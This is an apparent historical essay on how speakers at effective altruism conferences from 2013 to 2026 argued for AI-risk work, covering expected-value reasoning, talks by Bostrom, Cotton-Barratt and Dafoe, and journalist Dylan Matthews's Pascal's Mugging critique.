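# Talks on AI risk at effective altruism conferences, 2013 to 2026: what the recordings show

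## Effective altruism conferences and the record they left

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement whose members use evidence and argument to find the ways of helping others that do the most good, and then act on them. It took shape between 2009 and 2012, and its members have held conferences since 2013. The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), a charity, runs the main series, EA Global (EAG). Speakers there have covered malaria, factory farming, pandemics and nuclear war. Many have discussed artificial intelligence, often to argue that advanced AI could be catastrophic for humanity and that people who want to do good should fund or do work on the problem.

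CEA filmed many of these talks and transcribed some. The recordings show how speakers made the case for working on AI risk to people who had come partly to decide where to give money and what careers to pursue. They also make it possible to test a plausible account of the period, in which speakers first compared AI with other causes, then treated that comparison as settled and argued for particular careers and policies. But the surviving recordings are a patchy sample, and changes in the conferences themselves could produce the same pattern even if nobody changed their mind.

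### How effective altruists choose between problems

The early movement was mostly about giving. EA Forum's *History of effective altruism* says that Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher, calculated that one charity could cure a person of blindness for about £24. If he earned a professor's salary and lived like a student, he could pay for around 42,000 cures in his lifetime. In November 2009 he, William MacAskill and Bernadette Young launched Giving What We Can, a society whose members commit a substantial part of their income to effective charities. Within a year 64 people had joined.

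Ord's calculation works when the donor already knows what to buy. To decide whether blindness, factory farming or a future pandemic deserves the money, effective altruists use a rougher method. They ask how much good it would do to solve a problem (scale), how little money and work the problem already gets (neglectedness), and how much progress extra money and work would bring (tractability). MacAskill named all three when he closed the 2015 conference in California. According to an attendee's report in HuffPost, *Elon Musk, Superintelligence, and Maximizing Social Good*, he said the movement could make progress on "some of the biggest, most neglected and most tractable problems in the world". A high score on one count doesn't make up for a very low score on another, so a vast problem that nobody can do anything about is a poor use of a donation.

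Farmed shrimp are a good example. Their numbers are enormous, and in 2022 very few people worked on their welfare. Backstage at EA Global in London that year, Andrés Jiménez Zorrilla of the Shrimp Welfare Project worried that if he didn't talk about shrimp, maybe no one else would. Angelina Li, who organised his panel, tells this story in a tenth-anniversary post by the Centre for Effective Altruism (2025) and says the project has since dramatically improved welfare standards on shrimp farms. She doesn't use the three terms, but the case fits them. Her account is of her own event, and she credits earlier researchers and funders as well as the panel.

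Effective altruists commonly calculate an outcome's expected value by multiplying its value by its probability. A small chance of an immense loss can therefore outweigh a sure but modest gain. This is how existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of permanent loss of humanity's potential, came to compete with malaria nets. The HuffPost writer used this reasoning to explain why AI had a place at a conference about doing good, saying that research on the danger might do an extraordinary amount of good even if catastrophe was unlikely. The expected value of such research is higher still for longtermists, who think that effects on the far future are a leading moral priority today. According to the EA Forum history, Nick Beckstead's 2013 doctoral thesis and Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* drew many members towards longtermism and AI safety.

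### The conferences, 2013 to 2026

Leverage Research, a research group separate from CEA, organised the first gathering, a week-long Effective Altruism Summit in the San Francisco Bay Area. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of effective altruism* dates it to 30 June to 6 July 2013. Sixty people met in a house. On the opening Sunday, according to The Life You Can Save's *Effective Altruism Summit Day 1*, they did icebreakers and then heard from eight organisations. These included an animal charity as well as Giving What We Can and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which worked on risks from advanced AI. The keynote speakers included the philosopher Peter Singer and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. Some of the summit survives on video, and an answer in the forum thread *When Did EA Start?* links to the recordings.

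EA Global began in 2015 with three events within a month. The largest was held on Google's campus in Mountain View, California, from 31 July to 2 August. More than 800 people applied to attend, and more than 400 came. The organisers expected around 300 people in Oxford and 100 in Melbourne. The Mountain View event included talks on global poverty, animal advocacy and policy change, as well as workshops on choosing a career. Its centrepiece was a panel on AI with Elon Musk.

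The regional series, EAGx, began on 30 April 2016 with simultaneous events in Boston and Berkeley. The name is modelled on TEDx, and local members choose the speakers and audience while CEA provides money and support. By the tenth anniversary there had been 67 EAGx conferences and 18 EA Summits, a smaller format that CEA introduced in 2024. These Summits share only their name with the 2013 gathering. Keßeler (2026), in *Celebrating 10 years of EAGx*, counts more than 24,500 attendees at these events, in 20 countries.

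EA Global went online during the pandemic and came back much larger. Applications peaked in 2022. Late that year the cryptocurrency exchange FTX went bankrupt, and a foundation that had been a significant funder of EA projects collapsed with it. CEA spent 2023 cutting the cost of its events, and applications fell for two years.

Attendance has since recovered. Li, McCurdy and colleagues report in *CEA is growing again* (2026) that 2,943 different people attended EA Global events in 2025, up from 2,294 the year before. The London conference in June drew 1,596 people, the most at any EA Global to that date, and in October EA Global was held in New York for the first time. EA Connect, an online event in December, was larger still. For 2026, the organiser IvanB announced conferences in San Francisco in February, in London at the end of May and on the US East Coast. CEA later scheduled the third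 for New York on 16 to 18 October. Solar (2026), another organiser, wrote shortly before the London deadline that applications had already passed the previous year's total.

### Who gets in, and why donors sit beside job-seekers

Nobody can simply buy a ticket to EA Global. Applicants describe what they know of effective altruism and what they plan to do about it, and CEA staff decide. The Centre for Effective Altruism has published its approval rates:

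| Year | Events | Applicants | Approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Bay Area, London | 1,414 | 68% |
| 2021 | London | 1,768 | 92% |
| 2022 | Washington, San Francisco, London | 5,988 | 76% |
| 2023 | Bay Area, London, Boston | 4,036 | 76% |
| 2024 | Bay Area, London, Boston | 3,460 | 84% |

The figure for 2021 is high because CEA also invited people who would attend online. Overall, admission is fairly open, and CEA suspects that its reputation for being selective puts people off. The admission criteria matter more here than the rates. In 2015 the organisers chose an equal mix of core members, people with looser ties, and newcomers. Today CEA's *What are EA Global and EAGx Events?* describes EA Global as mostly for people with "a solid understanding of the core ideas" who already act on them, and directs those with less experience to EAGx. The admissions team may turn down someone who mainly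 wants to learn or to meet like-minded people. It says it does not favour one of the movement's established causes over another, but it expects applicants with unusual priorities to explain their reasons.

CEA has selected the audience at recent EA Global conferences for knowing how to compare causes and being ready to act, so a speaker can skip the comparison and go straight to the request. If talks from the 2020s compare AI with malaria less often than talks from 2015 did, part of the explanation may be that fewer listeners needed to hear the comparison. EAGx talks can help test this explanation because their audiences are newer to effective altruism.

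Donors and career changers attended the same conferences from early on because the movement treated money and labour as two ways of doing good. In 2011 MacAskill and Ben Todd started 80,000 Hours, which advises people on how to do good with their careers. A popular piece of early advice was "earning to give", which meant taking a well-paid job in finance or technology and donating much of the salary. At Mountain View the HuffPost writer met a woman who gave away 10% of her income, and a charity founder who gave away everything he earned above $10,000 a year and had come to find staff. Tyler Alterman, who ran the event, said people could recruit and find funders more easily in person.

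From around 2015 the central organisations played down earning to give. The EA Forum history attributes this partly to billionaires such as Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, whose commitments made money look plentiful and skilled people scarce. It adds that AI safety may have strengthened the trend, since the field had a relatively small funding gap and a large need for technical talent. This makes it harder to interpret a shift in the talks from comparing causes to asking listeners to work on AI safety. A speaker who asked for this in 2018, where one in 2014 would have asked for donations, might only have been following advice that had changed across the movement.

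Donors have continued to attend. CEA will admit someone new to the movement who has good connections in philanthropy, and it offers students and job seekers the chance of a free ticket. At the London conference in May 2026, researchers from MIT FutureTech, a group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, met staff of Longview Philanthropy, which advises donors, as well as people from the World Bank and the UK's AI Safety Institute (MIT FutureTech, 2026).

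### What survives of the talks

Most of what happens at an EA Global happens offstage. Attendees use an app to book one-to-one meetings, which CEA's surveys consistently rank among the most valuable parts of the event. In *A reflection on EA Global London*, Harling (2025) thinks it likely that the 1,596 people there held more than 10,000 meetings over the weekend, or about a dozen each if two people met each time. The event also had dozens of talks, workshops and office hours. Even the closing session, where MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse discussed effective altruism's relationship to AI safety and people stood along the walls, drew just over 400 people, roughly a quarter of those attending. The meetings leave no public record, so the recordings can't show whether a funder persuaded an engineer to go into AI safety research over lunch, even though that conversation is likelier to happen there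 than in a lecture hall.

The talks can be found in four main places. CEA's YouTube channel has the videos. The movement's website, effectivealtruism.org, has transcripts, mostly of older talks. An account in CEA's name posts both videos and transcripts on the EA Forum, the movement's discussion site. Bergman's *EAG Talks*, an audio feed, has episodes from 2023 and 2024. They include Rory Stewart, a former British minister, on aid agencies and Evan Hubinger of the AI company Anthropic on models trained to deceive. Some entries in the feed have a full description of the talk, while others have only a link to the video.

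According to the EA Forum's *Effective Altruism Global*, most EA Global talks have a recording and many have a full transcript, but coverage varies by year. The Forum account EA Global had 383 posts in a July 2026 copy of its page. Of the ten newest listed there, one was two years old and the other nine were five or six. Four of the ten had a reading time of one minute, too short to include a talk transcript. The page for Mitch Riley's 2018 talk in London has a note that CEA plans to post a transcript and would welcome a volunteer to make one. To save money, CEA filmed fewer talks than usual at some conferences in 2023, though it still filmed more than 100 that year.

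Anyone relying on transcripts will therefore find many talks from the late 2010s and 2020 but relatively few from the years after ChatGPT's release, when AI drew much wider public interest. Videos fill part of the gap. CEA has lightly edited the transcripts, so they represent a speaker's arguments well but are weak evidence of hesitations or exact phrasing. Attendees' accounts also help, although CEA changed its press rules after 2015.

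### Four questions to ask of a talk

Asking the same things of every talk makes a keynote from 2015 comparable with a careers session from 2024.

- What does the speaker compare AI with? It may be malaria or factory farming, which is cause comparison proper. It may be another existential risk, such as an engineered pandemic, or one kind of AI work against another. Often it is nothing, and given how CEA selects its audience, silence alone doesn't show that the speaker thinks the matter closed.
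- Why does the speaker think AI matters? A small probability multiplied by an enormous future is one sort of reason, and a likely disaster within the listener's lifetime is quite another. Someone who rejects longtermism can shrug off the former and still worry about the latter.
- What evidence does the speaker offer? Thought experiments, surveys of researchers, forecasts and experiments on working systems all turn up, and they support different degrees of confidence.
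- What is the ask? That is, what does the speaker want from the people listening: a donation, a change of career, support for a policy, or only more thought?

Identifying what a speaker asks of the audience takes the most care. Some speakers name a job and tell people to apply for it. Others only describe a shortage of researchers to a room full of students, which is also a request, though a vaguer one. A lecture on technical results that doesn't mention who should do what next may contain no request, even if half the audience applied for jobs afterward.

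## Talks that compared AI with other causes, 2014 to 2017

### The argument from the size of the future

A donor to a malaria charity can say roughly whom the money helps. Speakers who put AI beside such charities in the mid-2010s couldn't do that, and several of them argued instead from the number of people who might live in the future. The argument runs like this:

1. The lives of future people count, as the lives of people today do.
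2. There could be an enormous number of future people.
3. If humanity goes extinct, none of them will live.
4. Advanced AI could cause extinction, and people today can make that less likely.
5. So even a tiny cut in the risk does more good, in expectation, than most other things a donor could fund.

The philosopher Nick Beckstead had worked out much of this in his doctoral thesis. He presented it online for the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI) in August 2013, under the title "On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future", according to GCRI's *Nick Beckstead Gives Lecture on Shaping the Far Future*. The clearest numbers in a conference transcript come from Dafoe, a political scientist then at Yale, who spoke at EA Global in Boston in 2017. He asked his audience to imagine a sustainable population of only a billion people on Earth for a billion years. That makes 10^18 years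 of human life, or 10^16 lives of about 100 years each, which is the "10,000 trillion" Dafoe gave. He called the estimate quite conservative.

He then mentioned a probability of one ten-trillionth, or 10^-13. Somebody who lowered the chance of extinction by that much would save, in expectation:

10^16 lives × 10^-13 = 10^3 = 1,000 lives

By Dafoe's figures, a donor would need to lower the chance of extinction by only about four in a trillion to match Toby Ord's 42,000 cures of blindness, even if saving a life counts for no more than curing blindness.

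Dafoe told his listeners not to take the numbers too seriously and called them "thinking heuristics". He had good reason to, because the answer depends entirely on how many future people one assumes. At the 2015 conference in California, people quoted a figure of 10^52 to a Vox journalist, whose article is excerpted in *My expected value is bigger than yours (from Vox)* (2021). On that figure, Dafoe's one ten-trillionth amounts to 10^39 lives, more than any conceivable malaria programme could save. The journalist objected that one could defend almost anything this way.

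The other number in the multiplication is even less certain. Nobody can measure whether a particular grant lowers the risk of extinction by 10^-13, by a million times that, or not at all. The grant might also raise the risk. If it raises it by 10^-13, the expected loss is 1,000 lives, so a vast future increases the harm from mistakes as much as the benefit from successes.

The same arithmetic applies to any cause of extinction. In *Niel Bowerman*, the EA Global page for a 2015 talk in Melbourne, the speaker's two examples are pandemics and superintelligence, meaning machine intelligence far beyond the human level. A listener who accepts how large the future could be has a reason to put existential risks ahead of malaria, but needs another reason to choose AI over engineered viruses. That reason could be that AI is more likely to cause a catastrophe, that fewer people are working on it, or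 that extra work on it would achieve more. The talks differed most on this second step, which Ben Garfinkel later questioned at EA Global in London in 2018.

### Bostrom in Oxford, 2014

Nick Bostrom, who directed the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), a research group at Oxford, spoke on 9 July 2014 at Good Done Right, a conference on effective altruism at All Souls College. This was a year before EA Global began. His talk was mainly about the danger of pushing in the wrong direction. Audio, slides and a full transcript survive.

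In *Crucial Considerations and Wise Philanthropy*, Bostrom defined a crucial consideration as one that would overturn the conclusions people would otherwise reach about where to direct their efforts. His example was a hiker with a map and compass who is working out the best bearing and how much water to carry, then notices that the magnet in the compass has come loose. The needle could be pointing anywhere, so all the fine-tuning was worthless.

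Bostrom used the term "deliberation ladder" for a series of considerations like this that point in opposite directions. His example, which drew partly on Eric Drexler's book *Engines of Creation*, was whether to fund nanotechnology. It could bring better medicine and clean energy, so we should fund it. But armies and terrorists could use it to make new weapons of mass destruction, so perhaps we shouldn't. Someone will develop it eventually, though, and it had better be responsible people, so we should fund it after all. However, the responsible people are already ahead, and more money would only leave less time to prepare. But nobody will prepare seriously until a large project is under way, and a project that starts early will take longer, so maybe we should start one immediately.

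Bostrom brought in AI at the next step of his argument. He argued that superintelligence could remove the danger from nanotechnology, but not the other way round. If humanity has to face both, it should face superintelligence first, which is a reason to oppose funding for nanotechnology. But opposing it would antagonise scientists whose cooperation might matter more. Bostrom saw no reason to think that this was the last consideration that could change the conclusion.

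He thought that utilitarians, who want to maximise total welfare, were especially likely to run into this problem. People who want a healthy family and a decent career can learn from the billions who have tried to get them, but nobody has any experience of steering the next billion years.

Bostrom compared the altruist's problem to chess. A chess program can't calculate every game to the end, so it looks some moves ahead and then scores the position by rough measures such as material and king safety. He suggested that altruists use a similar rule of thumb, "Maxipok", which is to maximise the probability of an OK outcome. In practice this means minimising existential risk, which for Bostrom includes a future in which humanity survives and spreads through space but makes poor use of what it finds. He said the rule would sometimes give the wrong answer. For instance, if some futures would be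 far worse than extinction, it could be right to accept slightly more existential risk to avoid them. A donor can follow Maxipok without estimating how many people will ever live, as long as they believe that losing the whole future is far worse than anything else at stake.

The rule still doesn't tell anybody what to fund. So Bostrom went through a list of developments and guessed whether the world should want more or less of each, setting aside for the moment whether anyone could do much about them:

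| Development | Bostrom's tentative view in 2014 |
|---|---|
| Computer hardware | Slower progress |
| AI | Somewhat slower than it would otherwise come |
| Whole brain emulation (running a simulated brain on a computer) | Probably less funding, but very uncertain |
| Biological enhancement of human thinking | Faster progress |
| The leading AI project's head start over its nearest rival | Large, ideally many years |
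| Solutions to the problem of controlling AI | Faster progress |
| The effective altruism movement | Faster growth |
| International peace and cooperation | More |
| Synthetic biology and nanotechnology | Slower progress |
| Preventing small and medium-sized catastrophes | Looks good, but hard to be sure |
| Economic growth | Very difficult to tell |

He wanted slower hardware because faster computers would probably bring AI sooner and let people build it with less understanding of what they were doing. He wanted a long lead for the first AI project so its developers could slow down near the end and add safety measures.

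The last row would have been uncomfortable for anyone who supported poverty relief partly because it helps poor countries grow. Bostrom used the example of a secretary in Oxford's computer science department to make the same point. The secretary sets up a mailing list that saves everyone a little time. He said the main effect might be to speed up AI, in which case the secretary has probably made the world slightly worse.

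Bostrom asked little of donors, although his talk had philanthropy in its title. He said that FHI was working on the control problem and that some friends from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), who were in the room, were also working hard on it, but in the talk ithe asked nobody to give to either. He advised avoiding hasty and irrevocable action and funding more analysis. He also suggested imagining a parliament in which each moral theory has delegates in proportion to its probability, and then doing what that parliament would decide. He thought that someone who meets a startling new argument should change their estimates by less than it seems to demand, because another such argument may turn up later. This also applies to the argument from the size of the future, so by Bostrom's own reasoning, a donor persuaded by it that afternoon had a reason not to move everything to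 AI at once.

Giving Compass, a website for donors, later passed the talk on to its readers.

### The 2015 keynote and the lost panel

A year later Bostrom gave a keynote, "Astronomical Stakes", at the conference on Google's campus. There is a recording but apparently no transcript, and the written descriptions give little detail. *Nick Bostrom* (EA Global, 2015) describes the subject in one line as the opportunity costs of delayed technological development. The bibliographic entry for *Astronomical stakes* (Bostrom, 2015) has a longer abstract, labelled as AI-generated. According to this abstract, Bostrom discussed the argument that reducing existential risk should be the overriding priority for effective altruists, and answered objections about infinite worlds and the possibility that we live in a simulation.

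The two descriptions are compatible. If the future could hold an enormous amount of happiness, every year of delay in reaching it loses some of that happiness, but extinction loses all of it, so safety comes before speed. According to the abstract, Bostrom also suggested that distributing bed nets could be highly effective at reducing existential risk. That claim is surprising enough that it needs checking against the video before anyone attributes it to him. The abstract also reports that he ended by recommending a diverse set of approaches to existential risk, including AI safety work and research into large-scale strategy. Neither description mentions an appeal for money.

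Other speakers also used the idea. In *Making sense of long-term indirect effects*, a talk on the effects of good deeds after the present generation has died, the speaker listed "astronomical stakes" first among the relevant hypotheses and credited it to Bostrom.

The best-known session of 2015 was a panel on superintelligence on 1 August, with Bostrom, Elon Musk, the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell and Nate Soares of MIRI. *EA Global Videos* (2015), an index of the conference's recordings, labels it "missing", along with eight other items. They include "How to make a difference in X-Risk", with Soares and Owen Cotton-Barratt among the speakers, and Ben Todd's session on the mistakes effective altruists make with their careers. A forum user, Xerxes, asked for the panel video in September and October 2015, and the compiler updated the index twice in 2016 without removing the labels.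 So the 2015 sessions most likely to have contained direct advice about working on AI risk are among those marked missing. Anyone who reads only the surviving talks may conclude that speakers started recruiting later than they did.

Other sources record some of the panellists' views. The HuffPost writer quoted Russell as saying that AI research should be about "building intelligent systems that benefit the human race". Inc. magazine's headline on Musk was "AI Is Going to Happen. Let's Prepare For It". On 3 August MIRI (2015) noted that Soares had set out his case for long-term AI safety work the week before. He started from the fairly general human ability to make scientific and technological progress. This premise is about what intelligence can do and doesn't depend on how many people will live in the future.

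The audience's questions are much better documented. In *Effective Altruism Global SF panel on AI*, a forum thread from before the event, the moderator invited questions about effective altruism, astronomical stakes and AI. The index names the moderator as Daniel Dewey of FHI. One person asked whether money or researchers were scarcer in AI safety, and whether a technically able person should therefore earn to give or become a researcher. Somebody suggested applying to a group like MIRI and telling it how much you would donate if it didn't hire you. The group could then choose the hire or the donation, whichever it needed more.

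That summer, a donor of ordinary means could reasonably ask what a few thousand dollars more would add to AI risk research. GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015) put the annual budgets of MIRI and FHI at about $1 million each. Musk had just given $10 million to the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, to pass on to researchers. His gift equaled about five years of the two institutes' combined spending.

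Other people in the thread asked which careers would suit someone without a gift for mathematics or decision theory, whether governments should start coordinating officially, and why there wasn't more discussion of regulating, delaying or stopping AI development. One asked what the panellists were doing to change the minds of charity evaluators, who still hesitated to recommend donating to AI safety. The thread doesn't show which questions Dewey put to the panel or how the panel answered. Some of the people these speakers addressed were already asking about jobs and policy in 2015, before speakers began to ask for interest in them, while others still wanted the basic comparison.

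### Cotton-Barratt's portfolio, 2017

Cotton-Barratt (2017), who worked at FHI, spent a couple of minutes on the comparison in *What does (and doesn't) AI mean for effective altruism?* He opened by listing what one has to believe to think AI matters so much: that the effects of our actions on the long-term future are the most important, perhaps overwhelmingly so; that AI may be the most transformative technology anyone has ever developed; that it could plausibly arrive within a few decades; and that people may be able to influence how it develops.

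He then said that he found these claims plausible but, rather than defend them, would assume them for the rest of the talk and ask what followed. Listeners who disagreed, he said, could treat this as an exercise in understanding how other people in the movement thought.

What followed was less dramatic than many of them may have expected. According to the transcript from the Centre for Effective Altruism, Cotton-Barratt described a "cartoon view" in which anyone who accepts these ideas thinks that everybody should drop everything and work on AI safety. He thought this was wrong, and that most people should not quit what they were doing. His main reason was uncertainty about when transformative AI would arrive, since different dates call for different work:

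| Time until transformative AI | What to do |
|---|---|
| 0 to 10 years | Help people who are already in a position to affect the outcome; there is no time for long training |
| 10 to 25 years | Build careers, networks, institutions and academic fields |
| 25 to 60 years | Lay solid foundations in technical research and governance, and care more about getting them right than about speed |
| More than 60 years | Build broad institutions that will help later generations deal with problems nobody can foresee |

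Counting from 2017, the windows end in 2027, 2042 and 2077. Someone who heard the talk, started a computer science degree that autumn and went straight on to a doctorate would have finished in the mid-2020s. This is why he told people in that position that they would be too late if AI came within ten years.

He considered several ways to choose between the scenarios. One was to do whatever seems useful in all of them, but people with vague plans miss good opportunities that they would notice only by imagining a particular situation. Another was to prepare for the likeliest scenario, but a person may have much more influence in a less likely one. He thought it better to multiply each scenario's likelihood by one's leverage in it, meaning roughly how much a year of one's hardest work would change the outcome if that scenario came about. But leverage falls as more people take up the same opportunities,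 and if everyone did this calculation separately, they might all pick the same thing.

Cotton-Barratt therefore wanted effective altruists to work out together what mix of projects the whole movement should have. Each person could then look at where the real mix fell short and what they were comparatively good at. He illustrated comparative advantage with Harry, Hermione and Ron, who must each do one of three tasks. Hermione is the best at all three but can do only one, so Harry and Ron should take the tasks where they are least far behind her.

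A project designed for one scenario can also do damage if another occurs. If people believe AI is five years away and tell everyone to panic, but it takes 25 years, the public will remember the false alarm and pay less attention when it matters. Cotton-Barratt thought that telling everyone to panic would be a terrible idea even if the five-year forecast were right.

He asked listeners to consider whether they could seriously be professional researchers in AI safety, and to check with others, whose judgement might be more reliable than their own. Most would find that they couldn't, which he said was fine. They could give money to support the research, though he named no charity, or help to build institutions for the longer timelines. They could also put some effort into the possibility that one of his opening assumptions was false, and everybody could tell others their real reasons for believing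 things.

In 2017, Cotton-Barratt spent most of his talk on how to act if AI matters enormously, and covered whether it does only in a short list at the start. He handled the comparison with other causes more openly than a speaker who leaves it out, because he stated his assumptions and invited people to form their own opinion of each claim. He concluded that AI wasn't the one thing everyone had to pay attention to.

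### Dafoe in Boston, 2017

In his Boston talk, "The AI Revolution and International Politics", Allan Dafoe went from comparing problems to recruiting in about 35 minutes. He was an assistant professor at Yale and a research associate at FHI, where he was helping to build a group on AI politics and policy. The talk is available as a video and as a full transcript that includes the questions. In his list of recorded talks, Dafoe calls it slightly more introductory than the one he gave at EA Global in London the same year.

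Dafoe started with the example of a research group that wants to reduce the harm from war and has to decide which wars to study. Small wars are the most common, and the civil war in Syria was getting a lot of attention at the time. But his graphs showed that the two world wars accounted for most of the deaths, so a group that cared about deaths would study those first. Some of his colleagues thought that democracy, trade and nuclear weapons had made war between great powers obsolete. Dafoe replied that effective altruists know you can't round a small probability down to zero.

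Dafoe then extrapolated beyond the data. No war has killed a billion people, but the sizes of past wars roughly follow a power law, a pattern in which very large events are rare but not as rare as one might expect. If, for illustration, wars ten times as deadly happened only five times less often, each tenfold increase in size would double the expected deaths, and the largest possible wars would account for most of them. Dafoe said that any extrapolation that wasn't extremely conservative led to this conclusion about the largest wars, but he acknowledged that there were no such wars to check it against.

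A war that killed everyone would also prevent all future lives, and he introduced his figure of 10^16 at this point. He mentioned AI in only one sentence, as a risk to the future that he and others, such as the Open Philanthropy Project, had identified. The statistics on war can give an audience reason to worry about rare disasters, but he needed other evidence to show that AI might cause one.

Dafoe talked partly about how fast the technology was improving. DeepMind, Google's AI group, had built a system that learned to play Atari games at a superhuman level from only the pixels and the score. Its Go program, AlphaGo, had beaten the champion Lee Sedol, who had expected to win by a near-landslide. Dafoe treated Lee's surprise as an allegory for humanity, which would want at least a few years' warning before machines overtook it at strategically important tasks. He thought "big things are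 going to happen with machine intelligence" sometime between the early 2020s and 2080.

To support the claim that AI is dangerous, he mostly cited well-known people. He quoted the physicist Max Tegmark and mentioned that Henry Kissinger was worried too, but told the audience he wouldn't go through his slide on the different kinds of risk. He did give Russell's explanation of the control problem. Russell had argued that serious people worry that engineers will build very powerful optimisers and specify the wrong goal, not that machines will wake up and decide to get rid of people.

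Dafoe's strongest evidence was a survey of AI researchers that he had helped run. They disagreed widely about when machines would be better than all humans at every task. As a group, they gave it a 10 to 20% chance of happening within 10 or 20 years, and a substantial chance of not happening within 100. They thought the long-term result would most likely be good or extremely good, but the median researcher put a 5% probability on an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction.

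On stage, a speaker described the survey result as an industry saying that its activities bring "a 5% chance of human extinction", and an audience member repeated it in that form. This overstates the result, because the survey asked about extremely bad outcomes, which can fall short of killing everyone. The researchers surveyed also had no special method for estimating the probability, so the figure is better evidence that informed people took the danger seriously than of how large the danger was.

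If the figure is even roughly right, however, Dafoe's case for reducing the risk doesn't have to depend on future lives. He had used 6.5 billion deaths to stand for a war that killed everyone. Five per cent of that is 325 million deaths in expectation among people alive today. Work that reduced the risk by one part in a thousand would then save 325,000 of them in expectation. This estimate is too high because it treats every extremely bad outcome as extinction, and somebody would still have to show that the work had any effect. But a listener who rejected arguments about billion-year futures could still accept this one. Dafoe didn't separate the argument about present lives from the one about future lives, and listeners who were convinced might have found it hard to say which they had accepted.

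The survey is out of date, since its respondents gave their views years before ChatGPT. Katja Grace and colleagues, who ran it with Dafoe, repeated it in 2022 and 2023. In the 2023 round, itself three years old in 2026, the median probability that the 2,778 respondents gave to an extremely bad outcome was still 5%. But they expected machines to outperform people at every task much sooner than earlier respondents had, with a 50% chance by 2047.

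Dafoe then explained why the problem needed people who weren't computer scientists. He described a conjecture that getting AI to pursue the right goals might not be very hard if developers have time to test the finished system, much as companies test a drug before they sell it, but might be almost impossible without that time. A company or country in a race has a strong incentive to skip the tests, so AI safety could depend on international politics as much as on engineering. He quoted Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, on the need to avoid a race to the finish in which developers cut corners on safety.

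Dafoe called the conjecture plausible and did not claim to have shown it. The conjecture assumes that a faulty system would fail its tests. In the discussion afterwards, he said it was only about whether one person who knows what they want can build a machine that advances that goal, and that whether humanity can agree on what to want was a separate question.

He then described the work that needed doing, including mathematical models of technology races, surveys of the public and of elites, and research on how AI would affect the military balance. The work also covered governance, from the algorithms that courts use in sentencing to the voting rules for a body that might one day decide how to test and deploy superintelligence. He said the field needed "virtually every skill set", including operations, administration, policy engagement and media strategy. He pointed listeners to a careers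 guide for AI policy and a reading list, and told them to "just reach out to me", but didn't ask for donations.

Dafoe's invitation was much broader than Cotton-Barratt's. Cotton-Barratt expected most of his listeners to find that they weren't suited to technical safety research, and told them to keep their jobs. Dafoe described a different kind of work, which he said was at the stage technical safety had been at two years earlier, when only a handful of people in the world worked on it full-time. A field that small could use almost any capable person, and Dafoe also had his own group to build.

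An audience member asked why, if there is a 5% chance of extinction, we shouldn't leave AI alone. Dafoe answered that AI could also help to cure diseases such as Alzheimer's, so there was a real trade-off. He added that stopping was politically infeasible, so it was not a viable strategy even for someone who thought the trade-off favoured it. He said he could talk a lot more about this but did not give his reasons. When asked what humanity should want from such machines, he said this was a hard question that needed people working on it, and he asked the audience for help.

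## Reports by people who attended

Attendees can describe what the recordings leave out, such as conversations in the corridors and what newcomers to the movement thought the conference was about. But each attendee heard only a tiny share of the conversations, and those who left worried or delighted had more reason to write about it than those with milder reactions.

Jeff Kaufman, who blogs as jefftk, was one of the speakers who argued for prioritizing global poverty in 2015. In a talk called *Why Global Poverty?*, he told listeners that if they asked around, people would mostly name existential risk and animal suffering as more pressing. Dylan Matthews, then a journalist at Vox, asked around on Google's campus that summer and heard mainly about AI.

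### Matthews in Mountain View, 2015

Matthews was already sympathetic to effective altruism when he arrived. His first article on the movement, in 2013, followed three people who were earning to give. In a later Vox piece, excerpted by REDEF, he wrote that the "moral seriousness" of people like these had fascinated him. He knew that some members worried about AI, but he still thought of the movement as "the bednets and cage-free commitments people" (Matthews, 2026, *The AI people have been right a lot*). At the conference, most of his conversations with attendees were about AI risk.

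Vox's *I spent a weekend at Google talking with nerds about charity* (2015) reported that several attendees had called global poverty a "rounding error" compared with preventing an AI apocalypse. It described the panel with Elon Musk and Nick Bostrom as the "most hyped event" of the weekend, a phrase quoted in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Has Effective Altruism Lost Its Focus on Real Problems?* (2015).

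He thought the membership helped to explain this. The movement was "very white, very male" and full of people from the technology industry, and he accused it of favouring ideas that reflected its members' class and interests. He wrote that computer science graduates had persuaded one another that the world most needed computer science research. The members' backgrounds don't settle whether AI is dangerous, but they are a reason to give less weight to the agreement he found there, because people with similar training who talk mostly to each other don't form their opinions independently.

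Matthews also worried about how much effort went into promoting effective altruism itself. He warned that a movement can become very good at expanding without being good at helping anyone. He still praised GiveWell, which evaluates charities, and the Humane League's campaigns for farm animals.

Other outlets quickly simplified the story. Boing Boing (2015) wrote that effective altruists had apparently decided that a coming AI uprising was far more important than any other humanitarian effort. Matthews had reported a remark he heard from several people, but Boing Boing presented it as the position of the whole movement.

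### The ten-dollar spell

Matthews told people at the conference that he wasn't sure human-level AI was possible, or that intelligence alone would let a machine dominate people. They commonly answered that his doubts hardly mattered, because with 10^52 future people at stake, even a minute chance of reducing the risk would do more good than anything done about poverty.

He explained where such numbers come from. About 108 billion people have lived so far. If humanity lasts another 50 million years and current trends hold, the total will be about 3 quadrillion, and everyone born up to 2015 will make up 0.0036% of it. Bostrom's figure of 10^52 lives also requires assuming that people will learn to travel between solar systems and emulate human brains on computers.

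Matthews objected that this reasoning could defend almost anything. He imagined a wizard who says that humanity is about to go extinct unless you give him $10 to cast a spell. You don't believe him, but you can't be completely certain that he is lying. Suppose you put the chance that he is telling the truth at 10^-45, which is one in a billion billion billion billion billion. The expected benefit of paying is then:

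10^52 lives × 10^-45 = 10^7 = 10 million lives

In the puzzle philosophers call Pascal's Mugging, after Pascal's wager on the existence of God, a wizard asks you for $10 to save ten million people. No charity can save that many people for $10, so you should pay. By that reasoning, you should also pay the next wizard and anyone else with a story about extinction. The calculation uses no facts about magic, and it used no facts about AI when attendees gave the same answer about AI.

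Matthews's other objection was that people made the probabilities up. Perhaps $1,000 given to MIRI lowers the chance of an AI catastrophe by 10^-17, or by only 10^-66. With 10^52 lives at stake, the donor saves 10^35 lives in expectation if the larger figure is right, and a hundred-trillionth of one life if the smaller one is. Matthews didn't believe anybody understood the risk well enough to say which figure was right.

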